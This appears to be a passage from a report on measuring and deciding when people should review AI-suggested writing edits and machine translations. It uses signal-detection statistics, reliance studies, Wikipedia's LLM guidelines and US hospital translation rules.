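criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance between the peaks of the two curves is d' ("d prime"). It is 0 if the reviewer accepts flawed edits as often as sound ones, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. Unlike confidence-weighted accuracy, it doesn't go up just because she feels surer. The criterion measures where she puts the cut-off. It is negative if she leans towards accepting edits and positive if she leans towards rejecting them.

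| Students in Tao's experiment | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked only | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Wrote reasons | 0.86 | 0.41 | 1.08 | −0.23 | 1.31 | −0.43 |

Writing reasons made students slightly less ready to accept suggestions, but it mainly made them better at telling sound suggestions from unsound ones. If they had only become less ready to accept, d' would have stayed at 0.49, and lowering F to 0.41 would have reduced their acceptance of sound suggestions to about 60%.

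For Ki's study of translation aids, the same calculation gives a d' of 0.64 and a criterion of −0.30 for participants without an aid. Those who saw a back-translation had a d' of 1.17 and nearly the same criterion (−0.27). Those who saw an AI-written explanation had a d' of 1.02 and a criterion of −0.04. The explanation therefore helped people catch unsafe translations partly by making them more suspicious of every translation.

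These values are only illustrative because they come from rates averaged over many people. Suppose one reviewer accepts 96% of sound edits and 60% of flawed ones, while a stricter colleague accepts 40% and 4%. Each has a d' of 1.5, but averaging their rates first gives 68% and 32%, which yields a d' of only 0.94. Tao's students differed widely in how readily they accepted suggestions. A team should calculate d' for each reviewer and then average the results. This requires showing each reviewer far more flawed suggestions than the four that each student saw.

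The formula also fails if someone accepts all or none of the edits of one kind, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding one half to the number accepted and one to the total. A reviewer who accepts all 20 sound edits then has an H of 20.5/21, or 0.976.

### When review is better than accepting everything

A reviewer who can tell edits apart may still make a text worse, because she also rejects sound edits. Whether she helps depends on three more quantities:

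- p, the share of edits that are sound
- b, the benefit of accepting a sound edit
- c, the harm from accepting a flawed one

Accepting everything is worth b·p − c·(1 − p) per edit on average. Review is worth b·p·H − c·(1 − p)·F, because the reviewer lets through only some edits of each kind. Subtracting one from the other shows that review is better when

c·(1 − p)·(1 − F) > b·p·(1 − H)

The left side is the harm she prevents by rejecting flawed edits, and the right side is the benefit she loses by rejecting sound ones. Dividing both sides by b·(1 − p)·(1 − F) gives the break-even point, the number of times worse a flawed edit must be than a sound one is good:

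c/b > [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − H) / (1 − F)]

She could also reject everything and keep the original text, which is worth 0 on this scale. Reviewing is better than that when b·p·H is greater than c·(1 − p)·F. The table makes both comparisons for a reviewer with the rates of the students who only clicked and for one with the rates of those who wrote reasons. The last three columns show the best choice for different values of c/b.

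| Sound edits | Reviewer | Accept everything | Review | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Clicks only | Below 2.2 | 2.2 to 5.0 | Above 5.0 |
| 80% | Writes reasons | Below 0.95 | 0.95 to 8.4 | Above 8.4 |
| 98% | Clicks only | Below 27 | 27 to 61 | Above 61 |
| 98% | Writes reasons | Below 12 | 12 to 103 | Above 103 |

A wrong comma probably does about as much harm as a right one does good, so c/b is about 1. When 80% of the edits are sound, the reviewer who writes reasons leaves the text barely better than accepting every edit would, and the one who only clicks leaves it worse. When 98% are sound, both leave it worse. In 100 such edits, the reviewer who writes reasons would reject about 14 sound edits and one flawed one, while the one who only clicks would reject about 19 sound edits and, on average, fewer than one flawed one. As models improve, a weak reviewer may therefore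 do more harm than good on trivial edits.

The result is different for an edit that reverses a returns policy or adds a threat to a letter. If a flawed edit does 50 times as much harm as a sound one does good, review by either person is the best choice even when 98% of the edits are sound. It therefore makes sense to calculate the break-even point separately for comma edits and for edits that change meaning.

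Above the upper limits, a reviewer with these habits produces worse results than making no edits. Translations are less likely to exceed those limits, because rejecting a sound translation may leave the reader with nothing, which makes b large and c/b small.

A reviewer can also adjust her cut-off to the stakes. If the bell-curve model is right, her best criterion is the natural logarithm of c·(1 − p) / (b·p), divided by d'. Suppose her d' is 1.31 and 98% of edits are sound. If a flawed edit is 10 times as harmful as a sound one is useful, her best criterion is −1.2, and she should accept 97% of the sound edits and 71% of the flawed ones. If it is 200 times as harmful, her best criterion is +1.1, and she should accept only 34% of the sound edits and 4% of the flawed ones, which is still better than rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly defines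 over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also compare people with whichever of two fixed policies does better, always following the AI or always keeping their own answer. Many of the studies they cite found that people with an AI adviser did worse than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the best possible result into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

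As a simplified example, suppose 80 of 100 edits are sound, and that accepting a sound edit earns 1 point while accepting a flawed one loses 3. A perfect reviewer would earn 80 points, and accepting everything would earn 20. The reviewer who only clicks accepts 78 edits and earns 26 points. If all 78 had been sound, she would have earned 78. Only 2 of the 54 points she missed came from accepting the wrong number of edits, so she needs help telling sound edits from flawed ones, and urging her to be stricter or more trusting would do little good.

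None of this counts the reviewer's time, which makes review less attractive compared with either alternative.

### Deciding before seeing the edit

H and F don't show whether a reviewer needed the tool. A writer who accepts "she depends on" may have known the rule and been about to correct the sentence herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They counted only cases in which the first decision differed from the advice, and calculated two rates:

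- Relative AI reliance: when the first decision was wrong and the advice was right, how often the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: when the first decision was right and the advice was wrong, how often the person kept it.

They tested these measures with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI judged half of the reviews correctly. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw which words had influenced it.

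| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but the other figures make this doubtful. Without the highlighted words, people switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the disagreements where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer in both cases, which looks like good self-reliance when the AI is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates d' from disagreements like these. Its method gives a d' of about 0.04 for Schemmer's averages without the highlighted words and 0.23 with them.

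Schemmer and colleagues call reliance on AI advice appropriate only if a person with the advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Neither group did this reliably.

A writing test can collect first decisions for corrections by having people correct each sentence before they see the tool's version. However, deciding first adds friction, so people may review more carefully in the test than they do at work. *Beyond AI advice* describes how researchers can instead estimate first decisions from a separate group that works without AI when a study doesn't collect them. Neither method suits a translation into a language the person can't write.

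According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, some studies report only the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. Like an acceptance rate, it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis found three common definitions of reliance in the research, along with gaps in how studies measure it. Until researchers agree on a measure, individual decisions are the most useful data a study can publish.

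### When flawed edits are rare

The break-even calculation held H and F constant as the share of flawed edits changed, but experiments on visual search suggest that they vary with it. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

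If the same happens with edits, a test in which half of the edits are flawed will overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in practice. Suppose the reviewer who writes reasons keeps her d' of 1.31 but, because flaws are rare, her criterion moves from −0.43 to −0.93. She would then catch 39% of the flawed edits instead of 59%, and accept 94% of the sound ones instead of 86%. That change would help when she reviews commas but hurt when she reviews contracts, where missing a flaw matters more.

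The evidence comes mainly from pictures, and the effect may differ for text. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock had people sort emails, of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious, and concludes that attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent. But Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people started counting more borderline items as belonging to it. Reviewers of edits seldom get feedback either, so some may begin to find fault with sound edits as bad ones become rarer.

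Adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51% of those cells, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. A majority vote is more likely than a single reviewer to give the more common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If three people each accept 65% of flawed edits and decide independently, their majority vote will accept 72%.

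Planted errors may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe a system already used in airport security that inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners who spot one are told at once that it was a test, and any screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

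In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Half of the students also got 50 extra displays that contained a T, scattered among the 250 real ones, and learned after each whether they had found it. The other students got a block of 50 extra displays in the middle, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra displays, and they hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra displays contained it.

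By analogy, a reviewer who sees only planted spelling mistakes may not get better at noticing an "unless" that should be an "if". Planted edits should resemble the errors that would do real damage, and the software has to remove them from the document as soon as the reviewer decides.

Results with this method are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier attempt, which used bursts of frequent targets, also made people report more targets that weren't there. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to lapses of attention, which would be a reason to keep review sessions short.

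### Testing a reviewer in a language nobody on the team reads

A team that can't read Estonian can't label Estonian edits, but it can still test whether its Estonian reviewer notices errors of meaning by using items of known quality, such as the translations with planted errors that Ki and colleagues used. Bilingual people need to check the labels only once, and the team can then reuse the items to test many reviewers.

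If no such collection exists, the team can plant the error before translating. It might change "Take two tablets a day" to "Take three tablets a day", machine-translate the altered sentence, and show the reviewer the translation beside the original English. Unless the machine makes its own mistake, the team knows how the translation is wrong without having to read it. A reviewer who approves many such items isn't comparing the two texts properly.

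This gives a good estimate of F but not of H, because the team can't tell whether the translations of unaltered sentences are sound. Without H, a reviewer who rejects everything would look perfect. Professional translations can serve as the sound items if they are accurate and up to date. Changing facts in the English also doesn't test whether the reviewer would notice an insulting form of address, so someone who knows the language still has to write the items that test tone.

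## When someone who knows the language must review

A user who isn't sure about an AI-suggested edit can decide on her own, check it with an aid such as a dictionary or a back-translation, or give it to a qualified reviewer, meaning someone who knows the language (or both languages) well enough to find the errors. A review takes time and either money or a favour, so nobody will ask for one for every text. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnoticed error would do, who would be harmed, and whether the user could notice the error herself.

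### A thank-you email, a journal abstract and discharge instructions

A hotel worker writes to a colleague in her second language: "Thank you for cover my shift. I will remember it." A chatbot suggests "Thank you so much for covering my shift. I owe you one!" She can easily confirm the grammar, but she may not know whether "I owe you one" means she is promising money, a shift or a future favour. She can look the phrase up in a dictionary and find that it means a favour, or she can keep her own second sentence, which is good English. The colleague will still understand that she is grateful if the new version is a little too cheerful, so she can reasonably decide alone. By the break-even calculation, a hesitant reviewer could even leave such a message worse by rejecting good edits.

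Edits to the abstract of a research paper are harder to judge. Suppose a sleep researcher drafts "Patients who took the drug slept longer, but we can not say the drug is the cause", and the tool returns "The drug increased sleep duration in patients." She reads English well enough to see that the tool removed her caveat, and she knows better than an editor would what her study can support. But she might miss a smaller change. "The drug was linked to longer sleep" is close to what she meant, while "the drug contributed to longer sleep" again claims that the drug was a cause, and a B2 reader may think they mean the same thing.

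So she should check the abstract herself, for example by asking the AI for minimal edits, viewing them as tracked changes and comparing each claim with her results. She should then have someone else, such as a co-author who writes English well, read the sentences that state the findings, which takes a few minutes. If the journal also prints the abstract in a language she can't read, a qualified reviewer needs to check all of that version.

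A hospital should have someone who knows the language review translated discharge instructions, however good the translation tool usually is. A nurse who reads no Spanish might use a tool to translate "Take one tablet once a day", and the tool might leave "once" in English. A Spanish speaker would read that as "eleven". Translating the sentence back into English could return "once" unchanged, so the nurse would see nothing wrong. Current tools are unlikely to make this mistake, but she would have no way of knowing if one did. Quality estimates can fail too. In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, many of the physicians who saw them approved dangerous translations.

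### What English Wikipedia asks of its editors

In March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited the use of large language models to generate or rewrite articles, with separate exceptions for improving one's own text and for translating someone else's.

Sources differ on which language edits Wikipedia's exception allows. Its guideline on writing articles with large language models, as it stood on 22 March, lets editors use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a version that allows only "basic copyedits", and Wikipedia's essay on large language models still described the permission as basic copyediting in June. This matters to second-language editors because "refinements" could include rewording for tone, while "basic copyedits" suggests little more than spelling, grammar and punctuation. The narrower reading is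 safer for an editor who wants to stay within the rule.

Both versions say that editors may incorporate "some" of the suggestions after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They also warn that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. A Wikipedia editor can check for this by comparing the new sentence with the book or article it cites, which the writer of an email can't do.

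The guideline doesn't say how good the reviewer's English must be. Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models says editors should use a model's help only if they can do so competently, but essays on Wikipedia are only advice.

Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation lets editors add machine-translated text to an English article only if they know both languages well enough to confirm that it is accurate. They must also remove anything the model invented and check that the text fairly reflects the sources cited in the original article, so even an accurate translation fails if those sources don't support it.

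Wikipedia relies on editors to judge their own language skills and doesn't test them beforehand. Other editors can find a bad translation later if they happen to know the original language. Under the guideline on writing, stylistic signs alone aren't enough to justify sanctions, because some people naturally write a little like a language model. That protects honest editors, but a careless editor who produces smooth English may go unnoticed until someone checks the facts.

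### The US rule for hospitals, and what journals ask

US health-care law sets a stricter standard. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule that implements it, issued in 2024, covers machine translation for patients with limited English. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

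- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

Discharge instructions will often meet all three conditions, and any one of them is enough to require review. Even an appointment reminder arguably needs review, because a wrong date could make the patient miss the appointment. A hospital could probably send a general welcome message without review.

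The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* require a qualified translator to have "demonstrated proficiency" in writing and understanding both languages. The translator must be able to translate accurately and impartially, use any specialised vocabulary, and preserve the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of the original, without omitting or adding anything. The definition therefore covers adequacy as well as the tone problems that back-translation tends to hide. It doesn't specify an examination or certificate, so hospitals still have to decide what counts as demonstrating proficiency.

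A bilingual nurse doesn't automatically qualify. The rule has a separate category for bilingual staff, who must show that they can speak and understand both languages, because their job is to help patients orally. A nurse could explain a treatment well in Vietnamese and still miss an error in written Vietnamese. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* describes a letter in which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told health organisations that an employee's own claim to be proficient isn't enough. On Wikipedia, nobody asks editors in advance for more than their own assessment of their proficiency.

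The law firm's summary also says that the translator must review critical documents "as soon as practicable", though the rule itself gives no deadline. Reviewing discharge instructions protects a patient only if it happens before she relies on them. If a hospital takes the phrase to mean that review can wait until Monday, a patient who goes home on Friday may take the wrong dose all weekend.

The translation requirement was still in the Code on 20 July 2026 and appears to have remained in force since then, despite two recent legal changes. In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026). In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under its regulations for another law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates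 Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that this change is limited to Title VI.

*What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, goes beyond the rule. It recommends two-step review for translated material, including discharge instructions and medication guidance, in which either a second translator proofreads the text or its intended readers review it. A second reader makes sense because people who know a language can still miss errors. In Galletta's experiment, strong writers missed more errors when a checker had left those errors unmarked.

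Academic publishers generally hold authors responsible for their text without asking how well they know English. Springer Nature, for example, has let authors use AI to improve grammar, style and tone without declaring it. Its policy still requires human accountability for the final version and the authors' agreement that the edits reflect their original work. The sleep researcher can honestly agree to a corrected verb. But if she can't tell "was linked to" from "contributed to", readers can learn little from her agreement about whether the claim is still hers. Publishers can hold her responsible either way, so she has a good reason to ask a co-author about the edit.

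### Wikipedias with too few speakers

The Greenlandic Wikipedia shows what can happen when people publish translations they can't read. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had filled much of it with machine translations containing grammatical errors and meaningless words, according to a 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation recounted in Eurac Research's *Greenland*.

In 2025, Wikimedia's language committee concluded that the Greenlandic Wikipedia should close. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but the committee noted that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. The site's only active administrator, who had academic knowledge of the language, had been deleting bad text largely alone. The committee wrote that machine tools had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language". Some of this nonsense predated chatbots and came from experimental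 translation programs that people had used before they turned to tools such as Google Translate.

Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on Wikipedias in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada related to Greenlandic, estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated text. These are all estimates, and the volunteers may remember the worst pages best. But even if the true shares were half as large, readers of those editions would often come across machine-translated text.

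The errors can also spread. Developers train translation systems on text from the internet, and for a language with few speakers, Wikipedia may be the largest source. A model trained on bad Greenlandic may produce more of it, and the next person who doesn't speak the language will be no better at spotting the errors. It is unclear how much this has harmed current models, but machine translation is already weakest in these languages.

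A rule like English Wikipedia's would have kept most of this text off the site, but it wouldn't have brought in any Greenlandic editors, so the edition would have been nearly empty. That is probably still the better outcome for an encyclopedia in a small language, because learners may copy the mistakes in an article that looks fluent. If there is no article, readers know they have to look elsewhere.

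### The case against requiring fluency

Requiring a qualified reviewer puts a cost on people who already pay more than others to work in a foreign language. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, measured that burden in a survey of 908 environmental researchers. The researchers' own summary, Academic Matters' *Non-native English speaking scientists work much harder just to keep up*, gives some of the differences between non-native and native speakers of English:

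| What the researchers reported | Non-native compared with native speakers |
|---|---|
| Journals rejecting a paper because of its English | 2.6 times as often |
| Journals asking for changes to the English | 12.5 times as often |
| Time needed to prepare a talk in English | 94% more |

The figures come from people's memories of their own careers, and an author can't always know whether a journal rejected her paper for its English or its science. The figure of 12.5 is also high partly because journals seldom ask native speakers to improve their English. But people can report their extra preparation time without guessing at anyone's motives, and they spend that time on every talk.

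Most of the experience behind these figures predates chatbots. A researcher who once had to pay an editor or ask a busy colleague can now get a corrected draft in seconds for almost nothing. If her journal required a fluent reviewer for every AI-suggested edit, she would lose much of that benefit. A native speaker could accept the same edits without asking anyone, although strong writers also follow bad suggestions. The rule would most burden people at small institutions, who are less likely to have a native-speaking colleague or a budget for editing.

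English Wikipedia's translation rule can exclude people in a similar way. A retired teacher in Bolivia may know more about her town than anyone who edits the English site. But if her English is at B1, she can't honestly say she can verify a translation of the town's article from Spanish, so the rule bars her from adding one herself. The English article may therefore stay three lines long.

In health care, a review requirement can delay a translation or prevent it. A large hospital can probably find a Spanish translator within hours, but a small clinic whose patient reads only an Indigenous language of Guatemala may find nobody. The Section 1557 rule addresses this scarcity for spoken language by allowing two interpreters to work in relay, for instance from English into Spanish and then from Spanish into the patient's language. Its definition of a qualified translator includes no such arrangement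 for written text. If the clinic withholds an unreviewed translation and offers nothing else, the patient goes home with instructions she can't read, when even a mediocre translation might have helped her more.

### Who bears the harm

These objections are strongest when the person who accepts the edit would also suffer if it is wrong. The hotel worker can decide how much embarrassment she is willing to risk in a thank-you email, and a rule that made her find a fluent friend first would only get in her way. She also has a colleague who knows her and can ask what she meant.

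A requirement for qualified review is much easier to justify when it protects people who had no say in the decision to use a tool and no means of checking its output. A hospital that uses a machine to translate medication instructions saves the translator's fee, but the patient bears a risk she hasn't agreed to. She can't compare the translation with the English, and she may have no reason to suspect that a machine produced it. Greenlandic speakers were in much the same position. People who didn't know the language enjoyed adding articles to its Wikipedia, and the articles harmed learners and the language's reputation.

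The sleep researcher's case falls in between. An overstated abstract could damage her reputation, but it could also mislead a doctor who reads only the abstract and prescribes the drug. That risk justifies having a fluent reviewer check the sentences that report the findings, but not every detail of the paper.

Asking who bears the harm also suggests who should pay. Under Section 1557, the hospital has to provide free language help and can't require patients to bring their own interpreter. Amano and colleagues similarly propose that journals offer free English editing and that funders help pay for it. A journal that wants a fluent reader to check every abstract could employ one. That would answer most of the objection about cost, because second-language authors wouldn't have to pay for the check.

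It doesn't solve the problem of the Guatemalan patient, because the clinic may not be able to find a translator it can afford. In that case, the fair comparison is between an unreviewed translation and whatever else the clinic can arrange that day. A remote interpreter could explain the English instructions aloud and ask the patient to repeat the dose. Section 1557 already requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one, and that interpreter can work by phone or video. A spoken explanation is easy to forget, but the patient can ask questions and the interpreter can correct misunderstandings immediately.

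### Reviewing part of a text, asking a colleague, or adding a label

A user who doesn't want to decide alone can send a reviewer only the passages that matter or that she doubts, instead of the whole document. This saves a good deal of money when the document is long. But someone who can't read the translation will have trouble finding its errors. Even with the best of the aids that Ki and colleagues tested, people approved almost a third of the unsafe translations. If hospital staff passed on only the sentences they doubted, the translator would never see the errors in the others.

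Choosing passages for review based on the original text works better than choosing the translations that look suspicious. A nurse can find every dose, date, warning, "not" and "unless" in the English and send all of those sentences for review. This still misses anything the tool has added to a harmless sentence. It probably also falls short of Section 1557, which requires review of "the translation" with no exception for the easy parts. A hospital could save money more safely by having translators approve a stock of standard sentences once, reusing them unchanged, and paying for review only when a doctor writes something new.

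For the abstract, a native-speaking colleague is often the best reviewer available, if she knows the field. Without that knowledge, she might "correct" a technical term or let an overstated finding pass because it reads well. She will help more if the researcher explains in plain words what the study found and asks a precise question, such as "Does this sentence say that the drug caused the longer sleep?" Colleagues who get no such explanation tend to leave the tone alone, as the native speakers did when they wrote advice columns with Japanese partners. A colleague who reads only the target language can judge whether a translation sounds natural, but not whether it matches the original.

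Another option is to publish or send the text with a label saying that nobody qualified has reviewed it. English Wikipedia does this with drafts. An editor may put a raw machine translation in her own user pages or in the site's draft area, but she must immediately add a tag asking for review by someone skilled in both languages. The tag also adds the page to a list where reviewers can find it. The teacher in Bolivia could still contribute by preparing a draft, checking the Spanish sources and leaving the English to someone else. Her draft may wait a long time if few bilingual volunteers work through the list.

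A warning label helps less when the reader has no one to ask. When a patient's discharge instructions are marked "machine-translated, may contain errors," she still won't know which line to distrust, and she could skip a medicine whose dose was correct. If the hospital has to send her home before a translator has seen the text, the label should at least include a phone number that an interpreter will answer and an instruction to call before she takes the first tablet.
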